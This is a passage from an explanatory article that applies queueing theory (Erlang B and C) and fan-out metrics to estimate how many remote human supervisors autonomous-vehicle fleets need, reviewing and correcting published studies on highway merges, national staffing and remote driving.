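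Neither figure is conclusive. The review covers people who take over from an automated system, which is easier for someone already in the car than for someone who opens an unfamiliar scene on a screen. And a supervisor who has answered a session may not yet understand the scene. Hickert, Li and Wu estimate that a supervisor needs 15 to 60 seconds per merge, including the time to understand the scene and take control. If understanding the scene takes ten of those seconds, a call five seconds before the merge comes too late.

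Calling a supervisor earlier means more calls. With eight seconds instead of five, the highway car in the example could cover 336 metres, so far more merges would trigger a call. A system that looked 30 seconds ahead would call a supervisor for almost every merge on a road with any traffic. The car would then have time to wait in a queue, but the rule would no longer reduce the supervisors' workload as intended.

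### The loss model

The number of busy supervisors rises and falls as it does in the waiting model, except that it stops at *N*. A request that finds everyone busy goes unserved and creates no further work. The times with 0, 1, 2, … *N* supervisors busy are therefore in the proportions 1, *a*, *a*²/2!, … *a*ᴺ/*N*!, with nothing beyond. The share of time when all are busy is:

*B* = (*a*ᴺ/*N*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᴺ/*N*!)

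This is the Erlang B formula, which Erlang published in 1917. If requests arrive at random, the share that arrive when the whole team is busy equals the share of time the whole team is busy, so *B* is also the share of requests that nobody covers. Theorem 1 of Hickert, Li and Wu applies this formula to merging. Their request rate is the total arrival rate of autonomous vehicles at all the ramps, multiplied by the chance that a highway vehicle could reach the merge point.

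A lone supervisor with a load of 0.2 erlangs misses 0.2/1.2 of all requests, or 17%. For larger teams, Virtamo, in *Loss system*, gives a shortcut that avoids the factorials. Start with *B* = 1 for a team of zero and add one supervisor at a time:

new *B* = *a* × old *B* / (*N* + *a* × old *B*)

At a load of one erlang, enough work to occupy one supervisor full time, the uncovered share of requests falls from 100% with no supervisors to 50% with one, 20% with two, 6.3% with three, 1.5% with four and 0.31% with five. If requests can wait instead of being missed, five supervisors leave 0.38% of them waiting. The uncovered share is lower because missed requests don't add to a backlog.

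The next table compares the smallest teams that meet the same numerical target in the two models.

| Offered load | 1% uncovered (loss) | 1% wait (waiting) | One in a million uncovered (loss) | One in a million waits (waiting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 erlang | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 erlangs | 18 | 19 | 29 | 29 |
| 100 erlangs | 117 | 125 | 149 | 152 |
| 1,000 erlangs | 1,029 | 1,077 | 1,141 | 1,155 |

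For the same percentage target, the loss model never needs more supervisors than the waiting model. That doesn't mean urgent requests need fewer supervisors, because their target should be much stricter. It is an inconvenience if one percent of requests wait a few seconds, but a danger if one percent of merges go without the help they need. As in the waiting model, a stricter target increases the number of supervisors proportionally more for a small fleet than for a large one.

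### The theorem's conditions

Theorem 1 requires λ, the rate at which requests arrive, to be lower than μ, the rate at which one supervisor finishes them. Read literally, this limits the load to less than one erlang, however large the team. Hickert, Li and Wu's examples have loads in the tens of erlangs, so they break this condition.

The condition is unnecessary. Even the waiting model requires only that λ be lower than *N* × μ, and the loss model has no queue that could grow. At most *N* supervisors can be busy, so the loss model reaches a steady state at any load, and a team that is too small misses more requests. If the load *a* exceeds *N*, the team misses at least a fraction 1 − *N*/*a* of requests. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) gives an example with 9,970 servers and a load of 10,000 erlangs, where the loss model turns away just under 1%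 of arrivals and the waiting model has no steady state.

Hickert, Li and Wu's theorem also assumes exponentially distributed handling times, although those of real merges probably vary much less. The result still holds because Erlang B depends on handling times only through their mean. Virtamo shows why for a team of one. The supervisor alternates between busy spells averaging *h* and idle spells averaging 1/λ. The busy share is therefore *h*/(*h* + 1/λ), which equals *a*/(1 + *a*), regardless of how much the busy spells vary. The proof is harder for larger teams, but the result is the same.

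In the waiting model, the mix of 20-second and seven-minute requests made the average wait 2.5 times as long, but in the loss model the same mix leaves the uncovered share unchanged. This still holds if supervisors need a pause after each merge. According to *Erlang Loss Model with Energy Constrained Servers* (2026), a recovery period after every job also matters only through its mean, so a planner can add the average pause to the average handling time.

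*Sensitivity to the Service-Time Distribution in the Nonstationary Erlang Loss Model* shows that, as an exception, the distribution of handling times matters again when the request rate rises and falls. More regular handling times then typically raise the peak probability that no supervisor is free. This should do little harm when requests are short, such as merges of a minute or less, and rush-hour demand builds over an hour or two.

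The assumption of random, independent arrivals is more doubtful, and the formula does depend on it. With a load of half an erlang, one supervisor misses no requests if they come at perfectly regular intervals, because each merge ends before the next begins. The supervisor misses a third if they come at random, and more if they come in bunches. Requests can bunch when a traffic light at the foot of a ramp releases cars in groups, or when a tight pack of highway cars triggers calls at one ramp after another. Heavy traffic also raises the chance of a call at every ramp at once.

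### How cooperating vehicles reduce requests

The load also depends on how often a highway vehicle could reach the merge point. Hickert, Li and Wu estimate this by modeling a long highway as a ring road, a single-lane loop with ramps and vehicles at random positions. Let *d* be the share of the loop a vehicle could cover within the horizon. Ramp spacing on interstates in Washington and California gives values of *d* between 0.08 and 0.11, so they use 0.1, which means each vehicle can reach the merge point 10% of the time.

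Adding up the separate chances gives an upper limit for many vehicles. With 16 ordinary vehicles, each with a 10% chance, the sum is 1.6, which is useless as a limit because every probability is at most 1. The sum counts a moment several times if several vehicles could reach the merge point. If the vehicles' positions are independent, the true chance that at least one could reach it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%.

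Autonomous vehicles can lower this chance in two ways. A connected vehicle broadcasts its planned path, so the system knows where it will be in five seconds and blocks only a stretch as long as the car, instead of all the road it might reach. A cooperative connected vehicle also adjusts its speed to leave a gap for the merging car. On a single-lane road, it also holds back every vehicle behind it.

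Theorem 2 measures the value of this blocking. Suppose *S* of the vehicles on the loop cooperate and a human-driven car is at distance *h* from the merge point. The car can cause a call only if *h* is at most *d* and no cooperating vehicle is between it and the merge point. Each cooperating vehicle is farther away than *h* with probability 1 − *h*, so all of them are with probability (1 − *h*)ˢ. Adding this up over all distances from 0 to *d* gives:

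(1 − (1 − *d*)ˢ⁺¹) / (*S* + 1)

With *d* = 0.1 and *S* = 5, the result is (1 − 0.9⁶)/6, or 0.078. Without cooperation it would be 0.1, so cooperation makes each human-driven car about 22% less likely to cause a call.

The theorem is worded more broadly than this. It gives 0.078 as a limit on the chance that any vehicle could reach the merge point, but the derivation covers only one human-driven car. The paper's example correctly adds up the terms for all such cars. For the whole loop, a call occurs when the vehicle nearest the merge point is human-driven (11 times in 16) and within reach (81%). The chance of a call is therefore 11/16 × 81%, or 56%, about seven times the figure in the theorem.

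| 16 vehicles on the loop, *d* = 0.1 | Sum of separate chances | Actual chance of a call |
|---|---|---|
| None connected | 1.6 | 81% |
| 5 connected, 11 human-driven | 1.1 | 69% |
| 5 cooperating, 11 human-driven | 0.86 | 56% |

The table ignores the length of the connected cars themselves, which adds very little.

Cooperation may help more than the uniform case suggests, because other cars bunch up behind a vehicle that slows down, where they cannot interfere with the merge. Hickert, Li and Wu model this by making human-driven cars more likely to follow closely behind a cooperating vehicle. With five cooperating vehicles, the chance that a given human-driven car makes a supervisor necessary then drops from 0.078 to 0.052. The paper's staffing estimate uses these lower values, so the chance that a merge needs a supervisor is at most 11 × 0.052, or 57%.

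### Coverage at 30% and the ratio of 1 to 47

In the paper's best-known result, 30% of vehicles are autonomous and a team of 45 supervisors serves all the ramps in a network. The team covers 99.9999% of the cases that need a supervisor with cooperation, compared with just over 90% without it.

MIT News reported the result as one supervisor for every 47 autonomous vehicles, a ratio that has since been widely repeated. The article didn't explain which vehicles counted toward the 47, and it gave the coverage without cooperation as "below 99 percent".

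The figure of 47 vehicles per supervisor probably counts the autonomous vehicles that merge in an hour, so the same car counts again each time it joins a highway. Hickert, Li and Wu considered networks with 7,000, 10,000 and 17,000 merging vehicles an hour. At 7,000, with 30% of vehicles autonomous, 2,100 autonomous vehicles merge every hour. If 57% of them need a supervisor for one minute each, the load is 20 erlangs. The smallest team that provides 99.9999% coverage at that load has 45 people, and 2,100 divided by 45 is 46.7.

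Elsewhere, the paper gives the typical highway trip as 15 miles at 50 mph, or 18 minutes, with one merge. At that rate, 2,100 merges an hour come from only about 630 vehicles on the highway at any moment, or 14 per supervisor.

Hickert, Li and Wu also give a rough estimate that does not rely on cooperation. If every merge takes one minute of a supervisor's time and a trip lasts 18 minutes, one supervisor can serve 18 highway vehicles. Because only a third of American driving takes place on highways, they raise this to 52 vehicles on all roads, or 66 if highway traffic averages 40 mph. These figures are upper limits that leave supervisors no time for anything except merges.

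Without cooperation, the same inputs give a load of 35 erlangs if every autonomous merge needs a supervisor, and 45 supervisors cover 98.3% of merges. That agrees with MIT News. Coverage would fall to just over 90% at a load of about 44 erlangs, so the paper must have used a different flow or a higher chance of a call for that comparison.

### Why small cuts in load matter

A moderate difference in load causes the large gap between 90% and 99.9999%. In the network with 10,000 merges an hour, the 3,000 autonomous ones create a load of 50 erlangs if each needs a minute of supervision. If cooperation reduces the share that need it to 57%, the load is 28.6 erlangs. The table shows what a team of 45 achieves at these and other loads.

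| Offered load | Uncovered share with 45 supervisors | About one request in |
|---|---|---|
| 50 erlangs | 17% | 6 |
| 40 erlangs | 5.4% | 18 |
| 35 erlangs | 1.7% | 60 |
| 28.6 erlangs | 0.11% | 900 |
| 20 erlangs | 0.00006% | 1.6 million |

With 45 people, cutting the load by 43%, from 50 erlangs to 28.6, reduces the uncovered share by a factor of more than 150. At 50 erlangs, average demand exceeds the 45 people available. At 28.6 erlangs, 45 is about three standard deviations (√*a*) above average demand, and at 20 erlangs it is more than five above, so a shortage is very rare.

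The same effect makes cooperation appear to save more staff than it does. For 99.9999% coverage, a company needs 66 supervisors without cooperation, when the load is 35 erlangs, and 45 with it, when the load is 20 erlangs. Cooperation therefore saves about a third of the staff, which is worthwhile but much less than several orders of magnitude. It raises the number of highway vehicles per supervisor from about 10 to 14.

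The steep curve also means that a company that underestimates its load will miss many more requests than it planned for. Suppose each of the 45 supervisors needs ten seconds to recover after a one-minute merge. The load rises from 20 erlangs to 23.3, and the team misses one request in 45,000 instead of one in 1.6 million. Large teams are more vulnerable to this error because their reserve is a smaller share of the load. Virtamo points out that in a large system, estimating the load correctly matters more than allowing for random fluctuations. A team of 1,141 misses one request in a million at 1,000 erlangs, but about one in 160 if the true load is 10% higher. For 29 supervisors at 10 erlangs, the same error raises the missed share only from about 0.5 to 3 in a million.

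### More autonomous vehicles, fewer supervisors

Each additional autonomous vehicle adds merges to supervise. With cooperation, it also helps the others merge and replaces a human driver who might have caused a call. The next table applies the paper's estimates to the network with 10,000 merges an hour and one minute per supervised merge.

| Autonomous share of vehicles | Load if every autonomous merge needs a supervisor | Load with cooperation |
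|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 21 erlangs | 19 erlangs |
| 25% | 42 | 28 |
| 37.5% | 63 | 31 |
| 50% | 83 | 29 |
| 75% | 125 | 18 |
| 87.5% | 146 | 10 |

The cooperative load peaks when about 40% of vehicles are autonomous and then falls, although the number of merges to supervise keeps rising. Hickert, Li and Wu describe the same pattern, in which an even mix of human and autonomous vehicles is the hardest to supervise. A company that stopped at a 30% share would thus have taken on most of the peak supervision load without seeing much of the later fall. The fall at the end of the table depends on the model's assumption that a cooperating vehicle never causes a call, which makes the load zero by definition if every vehicle cooperates.

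### Cooperation in simulated traffic

Hickert, Yan and Wu replaced the ring road with simulated traffic on real highways in three California counties. Their cooperating vehicles use a simple policy and move to the next lane when there is space. The table shows the peak number of supervisors needed during a simulated day when 75% of vehicles were autonomous.

| County | Unconnected | Connected | Connected and cooperating |
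|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67 | 49 | 38 |
| Orange | 59 | 41 | 37 |
| San Bernardino | 49 | 30 | 30 |

Cooperating fleets needed up to 43% fewer supervisors than unconnected ones, and average traffic speed fell by about 3% at most. Most of the reduction came from vehicles sharing their planned paths. In Los Angeles, full cooperation cut the number of supervisors by 29, and sharing paths alone cut it by 18. In San Bernardino, sharing paths accounted for the whole reduction. When half the vehicles there were autonomous, the fleet needed more supervisors with full cooperation (33) than with path sharing alone (27). The researchers suspect that making room for other vehicles matters less where highways are fairly empty. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by having its vehicles broadcast their plans, which is simpler than having them change lanes for one another.

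In the same study, cooperation raised coverage by an average of 3.67 nines, from one extra nine at a 25% autonomous share to six at 75%. The researchers gave both fleets the number of supervisors that the cooperating fleet needed at its busiest moment. This left the unconnected fleet badly understaffed, and because the curve is steep, a moderate difference in load became a difference of many nines. The 43% figure is a better guide to what a company would save.

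### How far the assumptions hold

The single-lane assumption matters most for Theorem 2. On the loop, a cooperating car holds back everyone behind it because nobody can pass. On a highway with several lanes, an impatient driver can overtake and cut back in before the merge point. This would still trigger a call, so the merge would be noticed, but the saving in staff would shrink.

The model also assumes that the cooperating vehicles always follow instructions. Each must receive the message, have time to react and leave a gap without endangering the cars behind it. Hickert, Li and Wu acknowledge that a fast-moving vehicle just short of the merge point may be unable to stop in time. If one of the five cooperating cars in the earlier example behaved like an ordinary car, the chance of a call would rise only modestly, from 56% to 61%, so the scheme could tolerate occasional failures to cooperate.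 A network failure that cut off all five would return the chance to 81%, and it would affect every ramp in the area at the same time.

The cooperative merging system that UC Riverside (2019) tested on a city street required every vehicle to be connected, although the team was working on alternatives. The MIT scheme can work with human drivers on the road, but it reduces the supervision load to zero only when there are none.

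Hickert, Li and Wu also assume free-flowing traffic, which is often absent when most people are driving. In a jam near the merge point, some highway vehicle is almost always within reach, so nearly every merge triggers a call. The merging car may also have to stop and wait for a gap, which keeps its supervisor busy for longer. But a collision at walking pace is much less dangerous than one at 100 km/h, and a stopped car can wait for a supervisor. The paper leaves out jams because it is concerned with high-speed merges, which is reasonable for safety but makes its staffing figures unsuitable for rush hour.

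Supervisors who help with merges might also have to handle lane changes, roadworks and ordinary requests from vehicles that have already stopped. A shared team could let a stopped vehicle wait while it deals with a merge, but long requests would still occupy supervisors who might be needed within seconds. If 45 supervisors with 20 erlangs of merges take on 10 erlangs of other work without any priority rule, the uncovered share rises from one in 1.6 million to about one in 430. Coverage means only that a supervisor was free, and a covered merge can still go wrong while the supervisor is handling it.

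## What staffing do estimates for a whole country or region give?

Published estimates range from fewer than two vehicles per supervisor to about 21,000. The researchers used similar queueing methods, so the estimates differ mostly because the researchers made different assumptions about how often a vehicle needs a person and for how long.

### All driving in the United States

Goodall estimated how many supervisors the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself and could predict when it would need help. Americans drove about 14 billion vehicle-kilometres a day in 2017. He added 10% to represent a Friday, spread the total over the hours of the day and divided each hour's distance by an average speed of 45 km/h. This gave 25.3 million vehicles on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift.

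He also needed a limit on how often a vehicle may find no supervisor free. Call centres often aim to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds, which he considered too loose for vehicles that might call in an emergency. He chose to compare an unanswered request with a human driver who falls ill at the wheel:

request rate per vehicle × chance that no supervisor is free ≤ rate at which human drivers become incapacitated

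For the right-hand side, he used the medical records of American airline pilots, who had 50 incapacitating events in flight between 1993 and 1998. Assuming 2.5 pilots per flight, the rate was 2.32 × 10⁻⁷ events per pilot-hour, or one in 4.3 million pilot-hours. A vehicle that calls once every 397 hours makes 0.00252 requests an hour. Dividing the pilot rate by the request rate gives 0.000092, so at most one request in about 10,900 can be allowed to find every supervisor busy.

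The rule becomes looser as vehicles need help less often. If each vehicle called once an hour, the rule would allow only one request in 4.3 million to find no supervisor free, but if each called once in 100,000 hours, it would allow 2.3%. This makes sense if an unanswered request is as dangerous as a driver's collapse. However, Goodall applied the rule to Erlang C, which counts even a half-second wait as a failure. For a vehicle that can stop safely while it waits, the target is much stricter than the comparison with a driver's collapse justifies.

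With one-minute requests, the load is 1,062 erlangs at the day peak and 743 at the night peak. Under Goodall's rule, this requires 1,188 supervisors by day and 849 by night. At the day peak, each supervisor would serve about 21,300 vehicles and be busy 89% of the time. Goodall doubled the sum of the day and night numbers to cover days off, which gives a staff of 4,074. With ten-minute requests, the staff is 37,538, less than 1% of the 4.4 million Americans who drove for a living.

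The choice of target has little effect on these totals (a far stricter one added 6.3%), but only if one team serves the whole country. If 50 equal state teams split the day peak of 1,062 erlangs, each would need 42 people, for a total of 2,100 instead of 1,188.

Goodall's separate estimate for Uber also shows the effect of scale. Uber's worldwide trips in 2018 would have kept about 133,000 driverless cars on the road at an average moment. With the same request rate and one-minute requests, he estimated a staff of 72, with 18 on duty at a time. Each supervisor on duty would serve about 7,400 cars and be busy less than a third of the time. The estimate is optimistic because he assumed the same demand at every hour.

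### How often vehicles call

The 397 hours are the average time between disengagements, when a Waymo test car left automated mode. Goodall warned that test drivers had started some of the disengagements themselves, and that the cars had probably failed to detect some situations where they needed a person.

Actual requests for remote help have been far more frequent. Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in 2023, according to press reports cited by Hickert, Yan and Wu. At Goodall's average speed, 397 hours is about 11,000 miles, so Cruise's cars needed help 2,200 to 4,400 times as often as he assumed. Cruise's own test cars had averaged about 5,200 miles between disengagements in 2018, which is 1,000 to 2,100 times the distance between remote interventions in 2023. The two measures evidently count different events. For example, a safety driver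 might have waited out a brief hesitation that would make an empty car ask for advice.

The next table gives Goodall's totals for the whole country. The last row extends them to one request every five miles, or 5.6 an hour.

| One request per vehicle every | Staff with 1-minute requests | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397 hours (Waymo disengagements, 2018) | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |
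| 185 hours (Cruise disengagements, 2018) | 8,452 | 40,298 | 79,676 |
| 10 hours | 146,812 | 724,424 | 1,444,296 |
| 1 hour | 1,445,392 | 7,193,604 | 14,371,422 |
| 5 miles (Cruise interventions, 2023) | about 8 million | about 40 million | about 80 million |

At Cruise's request rate, remote supervision would take almost twice as many people as now drive for a living, even if each request took only one minute. Neither end of the table's range is a forecast. Cruise's cars drove in dense city traffic, which is harder than average American driving, and its software was less mature than today's. A current estimate would need the request rates and handling times that operators withheld from Senator Markey.

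A second American estimate has the same weakness. *Beyond Safety Drivers* assumes that driverless vehicles do 10% of the country's driving and need ten minutes of help once every 11,000 miles. The 11,000-mile figure also comes from California's 2018 disengagement reports, as does the request rate in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), which estimates staffing for a driverless taxi fleet in New York. Agreement among these studies is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

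*Beyond Safety Drivers* estimates that the New York area would need 103 supervisors at the busiest time if one request in a thousand may go unserved. Its inputs imply about 52,000 requests a day nationwide, and it assigns 17,000 of them to the busiest hour. In Goodall's traffic data, the busiest hour has about 7% of the day's travel, which would be fewer than 4,000 requests. The staffing figures are therefore probably too high for the paper's own assumptions.

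The paper's best-known claim is that one remote driver can replace 14,840 human drivers. The paper gets this figure by dividing the 200 million miles of driving a year that one supervisor on duty at the peak supports by the 13,476 miles that an average American drives in a year. Americans spend about an hour a day in a vehicle, so only about 600 of those 14,840 people would be travelling at an average moment.

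The choice of target matters more for a smaller city. In the same paper, Buffalo needs 13 supervisors if one request in a thousand may go unserved, but 35 if vehicles that have to wait should wait only 20 seconds on average. With ten-minute requests, a 20-second wait takes 30 more supervisors than the load in any city, because the team must be able to finish three more requests a minute than arrive, and each supervisor finishes only one every ten minutes. New York already has almost 30 extra supervisors under the first target, so its number rises only from 103 to 108.

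Both American estimates count only remote staff. The French government's transport directorate (DGITM, 2025) built an exploratory economic model of automated transport, using the Collines du Perche Normand, a district in Normandy, as an example. In the model, remote supervisors handle only the least critical hazards, and staff go to the vehicle for the rest, so a company that cuts its remote team may still need people close to every vehicle.

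### A million extra vehicles

Goodall also tested his national team against a sudden evacuation. More than a million people fled lower Manhattan on 11 September 2001, few of them by car. He imagined an attack on a city where people would leave by car, adding a million driverless vehicles to the busiest hour. Each vehicle would call for help at the usual rate of once every 397 hours.

During the night shift, 57% of requests would have to wait, and the average wait would be 8 seconds. During the day shift, 16% would wait, and the average would be less than a second. These averages include requests that supervisors answer at once, so the vehicles that did wait at night would wait about 14 seconds on average. Goodall staffed each shift for its busiest hour, so the team could handle the extra vehicles at quieter hours.

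Goodall does not state the handling time behind these figures, which affects how many requests would wait. With one-minute requests, about 1.4% would wait for the night team of 849. With five-minute requests, about 60% would wait. With ten-minute requests, the load of 7,850 erlangs would exceed the capacity of the night team of about 7,760, and the queue would grow until the surge ended.

The scenario is mild, because a million vehicles that each call once every 397 hours add only about 2,500 requests in the hour to the roughly 45,000 the night team already handles. After a real attack, cars would meet closed roads, dead traffic lights and police officers directing traffic by hand. If each of the million cars needed one minute of help, the whole night team would be busy for almost 20 hours.

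### Merges in three California counties

Hickert, Yan and Wu derived the request rate from simulated traffic instead of assuming it. They used vehicle counts from California's freeway sensors for Wednesday 1 August 2018 to reconstruct a day of interstate traffic in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. The simulation checked each second which autonomous vehicles were approaching one of 1,097 merge points. A merge needed a supervisor if the merging vehicle and one on the highway could both reach the merge point within five seconds.

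The table shows the largest number of supervisors busy at once during the day, with the daily average in brackets. Connected vehicles share their planned paths, and cooperating ones also change lanes to make room. In the last column, every autonomous vehicle has its own supervisor the whole time it is on the interstate.

| County and autonomous share | Unconnected | Connected | Cooperating | One supervisor per vehicle |
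|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 25% | 32 (8.1) | 29 (7.0) | 25 (7.0) | 5,067 (2,653) |
| Los Angeles, 50% | 48 (16.2) | 41 (11.5) | 36 (11.3) | 10,181 (5,317) |
| Los Angeles, 75% | 67 (24.2) | 49 (13.0) | 38 (12.0) | 15,329 (7,953) |
| Orange, 25% | 24 (7.2) | 22 (6.3) | 24 (5.8) | 3,406 (1,861) |
| Orange, 50% | 45 (14.4) | 37 (10.5) | 30 (9.6) | 6,785 (3,727) |
| Orange, 75% | 59 (21.5) | 41 (12.4) | 37 (10.8) | 10,025 (5,571) |
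| San Bernardino, 25% | 22 (5.7) | 20 (4.8) | 20 (4.9) | 3,400 (1,686) |
| San Bernardino, 50% | 35 (11.4) | 27 (7.3) | 33 (7.3) | 6,813 (3,387) |
| San Bernardino, 75% | 49 (17.0) | 30 (7.5) | 30 (7.7) | 10,171 (5,074) |

Cooperating fleets needed over 99% fewer supervisors than fleets with one supervisor per vehicle. In Los Angeles at a 75% share, they needed 38 supervisors instead of 15,329, or about one per 400 vehicles. Almost all of this saving comes from the assumption that vehicles need no help between merges, and little comes from cooperation. Supervising every merge there, even onto an empty highway, would have taken 82 people, a saving of 99.5%. Across all nine combinations of county and share, supervising every merge saved at least 98.6%.

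The simulation also keeps each supervisor busy for a very short time. In free-flowing traffic, a car that could reach the merge point within five seconds by accelerating hard usually gets there in five to seven, and then its supervisor is free. The earlier MIT paper on merging allowed 15 to 60 seconds, including the time to understand the scene. If each merge took a minute, the average load in Los Angeles at a 75% share would rise from 12 erlangs to more than 100. Hickert, Yan and Wu left breaks and the time between tasks to later work.

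Each peak is the busiest second of a single date, which the researchers picked as a standard weekday, so the table does not show how the peak would change with rain, a holiday or a large crash. Small differences between cells may therefore be due to chance. In Orange County at a 25% share, the cooperating fleet's peak (24) was the same as the unconnected fleet's and higher than the connected fleet's (22), although its average was the lowest of the three. In San Bernardino at a 50% share, cooperation raised the peak, but the average was the same as with path sharing alone (7.3).

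The researchers put their simulated rates into the Erlang B formula to plan for other days, but the paper is inconsistent about μ. The formula divides λ, the rate at which merges arrive, by μ, the rate at which one supervisor finishes them. The paper instead calculates μ as total supervision time divided by the number of merges, which is the average time per merge. If one merge arrives every second and each takes six seconds, the load is 6 erlangs, but using the paper's μ gives 1 divided by 6, or about 0.17.

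The mistake seems to be only in the notation. Erlang B, with the average loads in the table and the cooperating fleet's peak as the team size, shows that cooperation adds 1.2, 3.8 and 6.3 nines at the three autonomous shares. The paper reports 1, 4 and 6. The close match suggests the researchers used the right load but took it from an average hour, although they report using the busiest one. The gain would be smaller at the busiest hour. If the load in Los Angeles at a 75% share were 1.5 times the average during that hour, cooperation would add fewer than four nines instead of six.

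Hickert, Yan and Wu also compared separate teams for three counties with one shared team, and found that pooling saved more supervisors as the coverage target rose. For the average loads from cooperating vehicles at a 25% share, the Erlang B formula gives 37 supervisors in separate teams and 27 in a shared team at 99% coverage, and 63 and 41 at 99.9999%. Pooling would be easier in these counties than across a country because they are neighbours with the same traffic laws.

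### A remote driver for every trip

In *Human in the Loop Automation* (2025), Benjaafar, Wang and Yang model a ride-hailing service whose cars never drive themselves. When a customer asks for a ride, a remote driver takes control of the nearest idle car, drives it to the customer, completes the trip and parks. Handling time is therefore the pick-up plus the trip.

A remote driver can control only one moving car at a time, but a company can own more cars than it has drivers on duty because parked cars don't need drivers. A conventional taxi driver who drops off a passenger in a quiet suburb has to wait there or drive back empty, whereas a remote driver can leave the car there and take the next trip in another car anywhere in the city.

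Fewer drivers can also mean shorter pick-ups. Yang (2023), in *Essays on On-Demand Transportation Services*, gives the average time per customer as:

*s* + *s*/√(*m* − *q* + 1)

Here *s* is the average trip time, *m* is the number of cars and *q* is the number of customers being picked up or driven. The second term is the pick-up time, which is longer when few cars are idle because the nearest one is likely to be far away.

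Suppose a company has 100 cars and an average trip takes 10 minutes. If 100 drivers are all busy, a pick-up takes 10 minutes, so each customer takes 20 minutes and the company completes 5 trips a minute. With 90 drivers, at least ten cars are always idle, so a pick-up takes about 3 minutes. The company then completes 6.9 trips a minute, 38% more than with 100 drivers, as long as there are enough customers to keep all the drivers busy.

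How much a company gains depends on the number of cars per passenger trip under way. Yang analyses very large markets in which customers leave if no driver is free:

- With fewer than one car per trip, cutting drivers increases the number of customers served. At 0.8 cars per trip, the best number of drivers serves at least 20% more customers than one driver per car.
- Between one and two cars per trip, the gain in customers served disappears as the market grows.
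- Above two cars per trip, the company can cut drivers to less than half the number of cars with almost no loss of service. At three cars per trip, it needs about one driver for every three cars.

In the last case, pick-ups are so short that the company needs hardly more drivers than it has passengers on the road. Its ratio of vehicles to supervisors is then roughly the number of cars it has per trip in progress. It could report three vehicles per supervisor instead of two by buying more cars, without any improvement in how well the software drives.

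Yang also ran the model on records of New York yellow taxi trips. On 16 June 2015, a fleet of 8,000 cars could have kept about the same level of service with 42% fewer drivers than cars, or 1.7 cars per driver. A fleet of 4,000 cars, too few for the demand, could have improved its service level by 20.7% with the best number of drivers.

Some of this gain is possible without remote driving. A conventional taxi company can also shorten pick-ups by refusing distant customers or holding some cars back, but it may have to pay idle drivers. Remote driving may also be slower. Yang cites research in which drivers facing delays above 300 milliseconds tended to move and then wait. In some of the thesis's comparisons, the advantage disappears once remote trips take longer. The model also leaves out breaks and the time a driver needs to grasp a new scene at the start of each trip.

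The estimate for trucks is similar, but for a different reason. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, simulated Dutch freight tours in which remote drivers handled every trip. They found that 0.6 drivers per truck were always enough to avoid delays, and that 0.4 could be enough if the company accepted small delays. That is 1.7 to 2.5 trucks per driver. A driver can serve more than one truck by switching to another while the first is loading or unloading. In the paper's illustrative schedule, one truck is idle for 80 of 365 minutes.

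The simulation covers only 1% of freight tours and only the driving itself. If truck drivers also help to unload or deal with paperwork, somebody at each stop must do that work instead, which reduces the saving. Freight companies have an advantage over robotaxi operators because they know most of their trips in advance. *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2025) fixes the number of remote controllers, then plans routes so that the fleet never needs more than that number at once. A company that can move a departure by half an hour can fill its remote drivers' idle time without leaving a truck waiting.

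## How many vehicles can one person attend to?

The queueing models assume that a supervisor handles one vehicle at a time and works as fast at the end of a busy hour as at the start. Either assumption may fail because human attention is limited. A supervisor who watches several vehicles can miss trouble in one while looking at another, and one who switches quickly between vehicles has to understand a new scene each time. Robotics researchers studied this limit before driverless taxis existed and have their own formula for it.

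### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculated it from two durations. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to restore its performance.

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

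If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, its operator can help nine other robots in the meantime, so the fan-out (the number of robots one operator can serve) is 10. An ordinary car can be left alone for almost no time, so its fan-out is one.

For remote assistance, the formula gives the same ceiling as queueing theory. A vehicle that drives alone for 59 minutes and then needs a minute of help has a fan-out of 60.

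Olsen and Goodrich also warned that interactions take more effort as the number of robots grows. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood explain that the operator has to decide which robot needs attention next, recall what it was doing, work out a solution and give the command. The first two steps take longer with more robots, because there are more to check and more situations to keep apart. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), performance in Olsen and Wood's tests levelled off at about eight simulated robots. In a pooled team, software can choose the next vehicle, but the supervisor still has to find out what it was doing, probably without having seen it before.

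Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random points and timed how long they ran before getting stuck or reaching their goals. These times were longer than people actually left the robots alone. Users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early, and they often gave short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. A company that estimates its staffing from how long its software can drive unaided could also overestimate how long supervisors will leave vehicles alone, if they are free to step in unasked.

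Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, the time a robot keeps making progress after a command, and divided that by interaction time. *FleetScape* (2026) applies this version to drone inspections. In three pilot studies, each drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a lost GPS signal took 33 seconds, and the researchers added five seconds for understanding the situation. If every interaction took 38 seconds, one pilot could manage about seven drones.

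### Waiting and lost awareness

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting for its operator (*WT*):

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If the robot with nine minutes of neglect time waits one minute for help, its fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell call the second cause a loss of situation awareness.

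They measured both delays with 12 people, mostly student or serving officers, who each supervised four simulated military drones. The participants did two half-hour sessions, and had to change their plans seven times in one and 13 times in the other. Each participant had one of four levels of computer support, from a text table to software that armed and fired weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

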